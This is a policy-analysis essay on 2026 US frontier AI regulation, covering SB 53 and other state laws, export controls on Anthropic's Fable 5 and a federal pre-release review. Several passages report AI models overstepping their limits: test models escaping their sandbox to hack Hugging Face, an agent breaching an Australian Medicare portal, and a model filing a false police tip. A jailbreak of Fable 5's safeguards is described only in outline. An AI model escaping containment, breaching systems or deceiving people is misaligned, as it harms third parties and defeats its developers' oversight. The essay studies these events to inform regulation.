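The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts have inferred that states may not discriminate against that trade or burden it too heavily, even if Congress has passed no law. xAI relied on this rule, the dormant Commerce Clause, when it argued that Colorado was regulating work done entirely outside the state (Baker Botts, *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*). A developer could make the same argument against New York's or Illinois' law, since following a safety framework affects how its engineers work in San Francisco.

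States have a good reply in a 2023 case, in which the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers raise most of those pigs outside California. The frontier laws likewise treat local and outside companies equally, so a challenger would generally have to show that the burden on trade clearly outweighs the local benefit. That would be difficult because the main burden is publishing a plan that the leading developers already had.

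The comparison with pork is imperfect, because a farmer can keep some pigs in larger pens for California, while a developer can hardly train a separate frontier model for New York. The ban in the original RAISE Act would therefore have been more open to challenge, since a company that could not deploy a model in New York might have withheld it from the whole country. SB 53 may be slightly easier to challenge than New York's law because, as Gluck notes, it is not limited to models with a connection to California.

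### Free speech

xAI also argued that Colorado violated the First Amendment in two ways, by making it change what its chatbot Grok says and by making it publish statements about bias. The first argument has little bearing on the frontier laws as they now stand. They do not tell a developer which answers its model must give, although a developer that promises in its framework to block instructions for weapons has to keep that promise.

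The second argument is more dangerous for the state laws, because they mostly require disclosure. Their defenders can repeat Li's group's point that courts are more willing to uphold compulsory disclosure when the facts are uncontroversial. But in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. A developer could argue that its view of how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe is just as contested. The states would answer that each company chooses its own methods and thresholds, so the laws don't force it to adopt the government's opinion.

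Illinois's audit raises a further difficulty because developers must publish an auditor's criticism of them. Listed companies also publish their auditors' opinions, but those opinions rest on accounting standards that the profession has agreed on.

There is some sign that courts will accept AI disclosure laws. AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Joins xAI Colorado AI Law Challenge 2026* (2026) lists another case, *xAI v. Bonta*, under the heading "California AI Transparency Law Upheld". But a ruling on one disclosure law does not decide whether another that compels different statements is valid. A successful challenge might also remove only part of a frontier law. The New York and Illinois laws have clauses that keep the rest in force if a court strikes down one provision, so a state could lose its summaries of catastrophic risk and still receive incident reports.

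## 2026: what the first year of disclosure showed

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its requirement to publish a safety framework is the easiest for outsiders to check. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published one, but each had done so before Newsom signed the law in September 2025. SB 53 therefore did little to create these frameworks, though it let California's attorney general enforce them.

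SB 53 has not obviously improved companies' frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's experts, using evidence up to June 2026, graded no company's framework above a B-. These grades don't show that any company broke the law, because the experts were judging good practice and SB 53 sets no minimum standard.

Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for the California law in December 2025 and kept its older safety policy as a voluntary document. Any developer can do the same and limit the framework, which the attorney general can enforce, to the promises it can most easily keep. The voluntary document still carries some legal risk, because the law prohibits developers from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk.

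In February 2026, Fortune reported an early public allegation of a breach. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied this, as it read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods.

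The episode is some evidence in favour of disclosure. The group could make its accusation only because OpenAI had published both the framework and the model's risk rating. But OpenAI's defence relied on loose wording in a document it had written itself, the weakness critics of SB 53 had predicted.

No breach of SB 53 appears to have been proved in court. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the hack of Hugging Face, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to it, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). Poor safeguards alone do not violate SB 53. To win under that law, Bonta would have to show a more specific failure, such as OpenAI breaking a promise in its framework about containing models. If he wins under a more general law instead, the case will provide little evidence of whether SB 53 works.

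### Three incidents that California's rule did not reach

The hack happened in late July, when two models OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox and reached the open internet. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. None of these incidents triggered California's disclosure rules, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), and OpenAI itself revealed the hack. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported the state's position that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

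That reading of the law looks right on the public facts. Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The only other clause that might have applied covers models that deceive their developer. Constantin reports that OpenAI's agents had been breaking out for months before the hack, so OpenAI's monitoring had clearly failed. But monitoring can fail without deception, for example if nobody was watching the right logs. Even a deceptive escape counts only if it demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

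In the second case, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". SB 53 would not have required a report to California, because exposing medical records is neither a bodily injury nor a billion-dollar loss, and getting past a health agency's defences does not involve deceiving OpenAI.

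In the third case, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders, as The Business Times reported in *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026). The tip was marked as spam. Haiku 4.5 almost certainly took far fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If so, it isn't a frontier model under SB 53, and no mishap involving it can be a critical safety incident. Anthropic would have had nothing to report under the law even if the police had believed the tip, raided a house and shot someone.

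OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face hack by asking California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. It was the first major developer to request changes to the law. It wants the law to cover frontier models that are still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could get past "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

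| Incident in 2026 | Reportable under SB 53? | Covered by OpenAI's proposed wording? |
|---|---|---|
| Hack of Hugging Face, July | No, according to the state | Yes |
| Breach of the Medicare portal, June | No, on the known facts | Probably, if the agent's model was a frontier model still in training or evaluation |
| False police tip, July | No | No, because the model got past no security controls |

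The proposal would fix the clearest gap, although it is narrow and closely fits OpenAI's own accident. The monitoring duty may matter more than the wider definition, because SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline starts only when a developer discovers an incident. The Philadelphia police complained that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report the false tip. A shorter deadline would not have helped while nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip.

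Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, notes that the request came only after the company's own models caused the incident. OpenAI may also be able to afford new duties more easily than smaller competitors. That is a reason to look closely at the wording, but a weak reason to reject the request, since SB 53 already exempts small frontier developers from its most expensive duties.

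Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed the earlier bill, SB 1047. It would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. An escaped model that hacks another company might well have met that test. OpenAI could have argued that breaking into a website that hosts AI models falls far short of a $500 million attack on infrastructure.

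Neither bill would have required OpenAI to warn Hugging Face or the Australian government directly. Under SB 53, reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services. The victim of a break-in usually needs the information sooner than the state does, because it has to fix the vulnerability and find out what the intruder took. A duty to notify victims would also avoid much of the flood of trivial reports to officials that worried Li's group.

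SB 53 exempts the incident reports that developers file with the office from public-records requests, and the office's first anonymised summary is due in 2027. Until then, the public can't tell how many reports developers have filed, if any. A total of zero would be hard to interpret anyway, because the law's definition of an incident excludes nearly everything that went wrong in 2026.

### Frontier models trained below the threshold

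A single model above 10^26 operations makes a company a frontier developer under SB 53, but the company has to publish transparency reports and report incidents only for models above that threshold.

There seem to be very few of them. CSIS listed three in its comparison of frontier laws, citing data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than the threshold of 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

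Kaplan's figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning too, so if Kaplan had left it out, some of these models might have exceeded the legal threshold after all.

Anthropic probably remains a frontier developer, since "most" allows for a few larger models. Suppose a similar company trained three models with 3 × 10^26, 9 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 operations. Under SB 53, the company must publish a transparency report for the first model only. If it loses control of the second and somebody dies, it doesn't have to report the death, even if the second model is better at hacking than the first. All three models are above Europe's threshold of 10^25 operations.

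Outsiders can't easily check which models SB 53 covers, because the law doesn't require developers to publish their training compute. If a company releases a model without a transparency report, it may be breaking the law, or it may have trained the model with too little compute for the law to apply, such as 9 × 10^25 operations.

The gap will probably widen as training methods improve. In June, the Commerce Department stopped the supply of Anthropic's Fable 5 to foreigners for eighteen days. A commenter on backslashN's post guessed that training Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and that methods developed in 2026 could produce an equally capable model with a third as many. If both guesses are about right, a developer could now train such a model without exceeding California's threshold.

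Forecasters had mostly worried that the threshold would cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. Epoch AI likewise concluded from a projection that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. A threshold can cover too many models and still miss dangerous ones. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford a run of 10^26 operations, including companies whose models are mediocre, while the best developers need fewer operations to build something dangerous. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of models covered but miss more of the dangerous ones.

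| What the threshold measures | Advantage | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Operations used to train the model | The developer can estimate it before training | Misses capable models trained efficiently |
| Operations, compared with the largest run so far | Keeps the number of covered models fairly steady | Developers may not know how much compute their rivals used |
| Money spent on training the model | An accountant can check it | Covers less as chips and methods improve |
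| The model's capabilities | Closest to the actual danger | The developer learns the result only after training, and tests can miss abilities |
| The developer's revenue or total spending on AI | Can cover all of a leading company's models | Misses a small company with a dangerous model |

Kumar and Manning tested the second approach, using a law that would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. Their median forecast is that it would capture about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, a manageable number for a regulator. But because coverage would still depend on compute, a developer that trained its models efficiently could stay outside the law.

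A capability threshold would solve this if someone could measure capability reliably. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers voluntarily adopt common limits, and suggested pretraining loss as one possible measure. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text before its developer trains it to act as an assistant. It falls when training methods improve, so it reflects progress that a count of operations does not. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but he pointed out that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ a great deal in how well they hack. A legislature would also have to specify which text to measure the loss on.

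The best approach for now is probably to select developers by size or spending and then apply the duties to each developer's most capable models, however many operations their training took. This would cover Anthropic's efficient models and exempt small start-ups. It would miss a small company that trains a dangerous model cheaply, so the state would also need a power like the European Commission's to designate individual models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended that regulators update their compute thresholds and add other metrics as the technology changed. California's Department of Technology could propose such a change in its first review, due by 1 January 2027.

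### Three dismissals at OpenAI

SB 53 relies on employees to expose what a company leaves out of its reports. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

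Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The public does not have the evidence to decide who is right. All three researchers could plausibly argue that SB 53 covers them, since their work concerned the safety of frontier models. But the Act protects reports to certain officials and to certain people inside the company, and METR is neither. If OpenAI fired Korbak only for what he told METR, the Act's special protection would probably not apply, even if everything he said was true and important.

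The Act could have protected any of the three who had first raised the same danger with a manager, if the report concerned a suspected violation of the Act or a serious enough danger. The employee would still have to link the dismissal to the report, and OpenAI could still win by proving that it would have fired the employee anyway for mishandling information. An ordinary disagreement about how to run a test would not bring an employee under the Act.

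This gap is awkward because SB 53 also requires large developers to explain how they use outside assessors, and assessors depend on staff to tell them which tests looked suspicious and which logs to request. Developers have a legitimate interest in controlling what leaves the company, since an assessor's systems may be easier to break into than their own. A legislature could respect that interest and still protect good-faith disclosures of safety information to an assessor the company has already approved.

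Before the law took effect, Winshell (2025) warned in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who qualified for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The evaluators are in a worse position than the three researchers because legislators removed contractors from the bill.

Even evaluators on good terms with a developer can't publish everything they find. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. Anthropic had given METR a high level of access but, according to METR, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at confidential information that could speed up other developers.

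The arrangement let METR freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, reveal that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic allowed the study even though no American law in force in 2026 required it to. But readers have to trust METR's judgment, because they cannot check it against the evidence.

### Two reports on what to do next

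In November two groups published recommendations on SB 53. One was the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation. Its report, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), defends the law as a way out of an "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence that later laws need. The report nevertheless concludes that California must strengthen its system of outside evaluation, make sure the state receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

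They also argue that California's early choices will shape how the state manages these risks for years, including how much detail it expects in a framework and how officials decide which incident reports deserve attention. The state can make some of these choices without a new statute.

SB 53's first year looks mixed by the report's own standard of producing evidence. The most useful public evidence of 2026 came from what companies disclosed voluntarily, such as OpenAI's account of the hack and Kaplan's figures on training compute. OpenAI and Newsom both called for stronger rules within two months of the hack, which supports the theory that better information leads to better law but doesn't show that SB 53 produced the information. The risk summaries that developers send the state in confidence may have been valuable, but outsiders can't judge that yet.

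The list of contributors to the Carnegie report shows how few people work in this field. Cuéllar, who co-led the group that first recommended "trust but verify", has since joined Anthropic. Another writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI. The report notes that they did their work on it before they moved. California benefits from employing someone who knows the subject this well, but it will struggle to find reviewers with no ties to the companies.

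The other report came from Newsom's own administration. In September he had ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, including a version of the "kill switch" from the bill he vetoed in 2024, according to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. Two months later the state's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. The press release, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists its main recommendations:

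- the state, and not the companies, should set baseline safety standards;
- companies should undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment;
- companies should report more kinds of incident;
- companies should have verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- the state should be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

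These recommendations would have legal force only if legislators enacted them. Some go further than SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed. That bill required developers to be able to shut their models down, but it did not let an official order a shutdown without going to court.

The agency also wants the baseline standards to apply to all AI companies. This would address Newsom's earlier objection that size is a poor guide to danger, but it would abandon the legislature's stated aim, in SB 53, of sparing smaller firms. A two-person start-up could reasonably follow a short list of basic security measures, but it could not afford independent testing at every stage of development. The state would have to scale the duties to the danger, so it would again need a good way to measure danger.

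*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research organisation, defends the existing approach. It calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The events of 2026 only partly fit that argument. The compute threshold did become outdated quickly, as that argument implies, but it is part of a transparency law. And some useful rules wouldn't depend much on the state of the technology, such as a duty for developers to tell an organisation when their model has broken into its computers.

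The proposed cap on recursive self-improvement is much more vulnerable to becoming outdated. To enforce it, officials would need to measure how much of a developer's research its AI is doing and how much that speeds the research up. METR tried to answer a similar question with far more access than any state official has now. Much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about how to put it together.

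## April to October 2026: the United States government limits who may use new models

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos Preview and chose to restrict access to it, although no state frontier law in force could have stopped the company from selling it to everyone. Mythos was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them, including "zero-days", which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. It matters a great deal who gets access to such a model first, because a bank can use it to find and repair a flaw before a criminal uses it to break in.

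Anthropic gave defenders a head start. The launch partners named in its *Project Glasswing* include Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic didn't expect the head start to last, because it predicted that many other AI companies would have models this capable within six to twelve months. It warned that those companies could release them without safeguards.

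### How Mythos changed White House policy

Speaking in Paris in early 2025, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and argued that success in AI would come from building it. By May 2026 the White House was considering giving the government a formal role in vetting all new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

Anthropic's Mythos model was the main reason. In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with the heads of leading financial firms to discuss what the model could do to banks. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes federal agencies rushing to get access to Mythos, which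 put them in the unusual position of asking a private company for a tool that affected national security. The Pentagon had just blacklisted Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" after the company tried to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

The White House soon opposed, on security grounds, Anthropic's plan to widen access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Officials had presumably dropped the objection by June, when Anthropic announced a larger expansion after several weeks of what it called close collaboration with the government and others.

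The White House drafted an executive order and invited technology executives to watch Trump sign it on 21 May. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some guests were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had called the president that morning. Sacks reportedly told him that people in the industry feared a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement in practice.

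The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before release. The final order cut the limit to 30 days, which CSIS reads as a compromise between officials worried about security and those worried about falling behind China. The change also makes testing more manageable. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three months in which developers released six models. At that rate, the government would have about six models to test at a time under a 90-day review, but about two under a 30-day one.

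### What the order asks of developers

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Most of it directs federal agencies to defend their own computers, but Section 3 concerns developers. In the text released by the Federal Register, that section gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up a testing process and a voluntary framework.

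The tests are classified and measure how good a model is at cyber operations. The agencies must set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". After consulting White House and other officials, the director of the NSA, the agency responsible for electronic spying and protecting military networks, decides whether a model qualifies.

The order classifies models by their cyber ability, so it would cover a model that hacks well even if its training used little compute, which the compute thresholds in state law could miss. But because only cyber ability counts, a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. The tests are secret, so a developer cannot determine for itself whether its model will qualify and has to ask the government, which the order allows while the model is still in development.

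Under the voluntary framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can choose those partners together with officials. For example, if a developer wants its first partners to start on 1 October, the government could begin testing on 1 September. The order sets no length for the partner stage, so the public might not get the model until November or later.

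Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials keep the powers they have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

At the time, CSIS doubted that the order would make much practical difference. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release. The Congressional Research Service said that a voluntary review leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the danger. It also warned that attackers might target the sensitive model details that the government would now collect.

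### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released a stronger model in two versions. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners. Fable 5 was the same model with strong safeguards, and anyone could use it. A week earlier the company had written that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release at this level and knew of no other developer that had, so the decision to release Fable 5 must have been close. Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on the safeguards in the month before the launch.

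Fable 5's most important safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests as well, so someone who gets slightly past the boundary should reach only material that was probably harmless. The serious danger is a "universal jailbreak", a way of wording requests that unlocks a whole class of dangerous abilities, and no tester had found one.

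Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, found prompts with a narrower effect, which got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of their report. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening.

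Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export or transfer of either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times (2026) reprinted. The requirement covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Lutnick did not explain the danger. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

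Access returned in stages, as Lutnick's later letters allowed:

| From | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Selected partners | The general public |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Organisations on a government list, including their foreign employees | No customers |
| 1 July | A set of US organisations, with others under discussion | The general public, worldwide |

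Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore returned first. This order makes sense if the aim was to control who used the model, because officials could name the users of Mythos 5 but not those of Fable 5. It makes less sense as a response to the Amazon report, which concerned a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

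### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic later tested whether weaker models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that many of them could find the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It also reports that every model tested could write the same exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. If that is right, the order took a model away from the public to prevent something people could already do with other models.

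Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but others can repeat its tests on models that are still on sale, and the government's letter did not give its reasons. Although a failure of the safeguards had apparently prompted the order, Anthropic also reported that researchers at CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, had tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

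According to Axios, the administration complained that Amazon had raised a concern and Anthropic had not responded seriously. The complaint could be fair even if the jailbreak was minor, since a minor jailbreak may lead to a more serious one and officials had little time to find out whether this one would. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control office, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He left the analysis itself to CAISI, S&P Global (2026) reported.

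Part of the difficulty was the lack of an agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on four criteria: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion and probably on the second. A scale like this would have given the government and the company specific scores to debate on 12 June, though a developer should not be the only one to assign them.

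### Is answering a question an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

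Both powers fit the order badly. The first is the more plausible basis for restricting every foreigner in the world, but the Act requires an interagency and public-notice process before the department identifies an emerging technology, and Lutnick may have skipped it. In a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked him whether he had followed that process. Kessler later testified that "is informed" letters, which use the second power, do not need formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments. That may be true, but the rule behind them concerns particular countries, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for using it to restrict all foreigners.

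Export rules are also harder to apply to a model that a company offers as a service. If an engineer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to find the error in her program, her question goes to a server, which runs the model and sends back a few paragraphs of text. The weights never leave the data centre. Anthropic would almost certainly be exporting technology if it sent her the weights, but it is much less clear whether it exports anything by answering her question.

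The rules also cover releases to foreigners inside the United States, which are called "deemed exports". If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a Canadian in Boston, the law treats this as an export to Canada. This applies only if there is a release. The Harvard Law Review essay on the order cites a 2016 rule in which the department explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable 5 user never sees the model's weights, design or source code. The department had also told companies in three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that letting customers use software over the internet is not an export. Members of Congress have introduced a Remote Access Security Act to give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had it.

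The government's best answer is distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on Fable 5's replies. With enough replies, the competitor may gradually acquire the technology. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The Harvard essay responds by comparing chatbots to ordinary software. The rules do not treat showing a foreigner the version of a program that computers run as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. It is hard to see why slow and difficult extraction should count for a chatbot if it doesn't count for other software.

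Another theory, from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is that a single answer from a model could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to make something the rules already restrict. This theory would suit a narrow order against particular kinds of output, but it fits Lutnick's letter poorly because the letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item they would help to make.

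The rules also exempt software that its maker has widely disseminated. Anthropic could perhaps have used this exemption, and a company that had published its weights for anyone to download would have a stronger claim. Export law would then be weakest against the public release of weights, which nobody can reverse.

Legion LegalTech, the customer that had sued on 23 June, dropped its case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court has therefore ruled on the department's reading of the law, and nothing in the outcome prevents the department from sending the same letter to another company.

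### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the method in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks that method more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. When this happens, a weaker model answers instead.

Anthropic's promises about future conduct will probably matter more. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick based the decision to end the controls on Anthropic's agreement to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. He kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if the company did not keep its commitments or circumstances changed, Cybersecurity News reported.

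Anthropic's list of commitments is longer. For models that clearly advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give the government early access to the models and their safeguards, and have its engineers help with testing. It will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. It will also set aside computing power for government research and help write a shared, voluntary standard for the industry.

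Many of these commitments are sensible, and Anthropic already met some of them. But they are not voluntary in the way its 2023 White House pledges were. A company that broke one of those pledges risked embarrassment. If Anthropic breaks these commitments, the government may switch off its best products, and the company would have to persuade the same department that decides whether it has kept its word. Lutnick's public explanation was that the two sides had worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026), but a company would struggle to know when it had met that test.

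### GPT-5.6 and the choice of customers

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return. The company had been showing the model to the government for about a month and thought it might have to stagger the release. It did not expect officials to approve each customer or limit the launch to around 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

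The request came from the White House offices that handle cybersecurity and science policy. Altman wrote in a memo to staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026). Publicly, OpenAI wrote that it had told the government which partners were taking part, and that the arrangement was a short-term step that should not become "the long-term default". It argued that such limits keep the best tools from everyone, including the people who defend computer networks.

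OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, and it received no letter ordering it to comply. But Fable 5 was still switched off that day, and Altman had discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick two days earlier. A company in that position would have to refuse a request without knowing how the government would respond. In 2023 Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency, presumably one with published standards.

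In July the government launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that Trump's order had called for. Its job under the order is to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of fixes. CNBC reported that Gold Eagle would also put the White House in charge of deciding which companies get new models (reprinted by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). One of CNBC's sources said the government would have to explicitly approve who takes part in future launches to selected partners.

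A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the government does not approve AI releases, that companies take part in tests and meetings by choice, and that companies alone decide when to release a model and how widely.

CNBC's sources were anonymous, so their account alone would be fairly weak evidence against an official denial. Altman's memo is stronger evidence, because a named chief executive was telling his own staff how the launch would work. The denial may still be accurate in a narrow sense, since officials can make clear which customers they would object to without approving a release. The June order also invites developers to choose trusted partners together with the government.

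### A framework that few people have read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, a White House official confirmed this two days later and mentioned a meeting with industry the next day, but gave no details of the framework's contents. The White House then showed the framework to selected technology companies.

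In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the review framework. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller companies and developers of open models had mostly been left out of the previews. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, and Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the public did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether a developer that took part could still share a model with a foreign government. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

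The secrecy gives an advantage to firms that have read the framework. They can plan a launch around the review, prepare the right tests in advance and choose partners the government is likely to accept. A start-up with an equally capable model has to ask officials what they want, perhaps after it has promised customers a release date. Few start-ups can train such a model from scratch, so few firms may be at a disadvantage today. The problem is more serious for a company that plans to publish its model's weights, because it cannot withdraw them if the government objects afterwards.

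The limits also affect customers. If officials help choose the first users of a model that finds security flaws, a bank on the list can repair its systems weeks before a competitor that isn't on it. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, acknowledged that a secret NSA test, combined with a say in choosing trusted partners, would let officials favor some companies over others. They thought the security benefits outweighed this drawback.

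### Does this amount to licensing?

The export-control order of 12 June required Anthropic to get a licence to serve foreign users. It did not formally require one for serving Americans, but they lost access to the models as well.

It is harder to say whether the arrangements since July are voluntary or mandatory. The June order disclaims licensing, and no published rule requires a developer to wait. But when a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, Kessler answered that companies now know his office has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the spread of a model whose developer stays outside the order's process. Although Kessler describes the process as voluntary, that penalty makes it close to a requirement.

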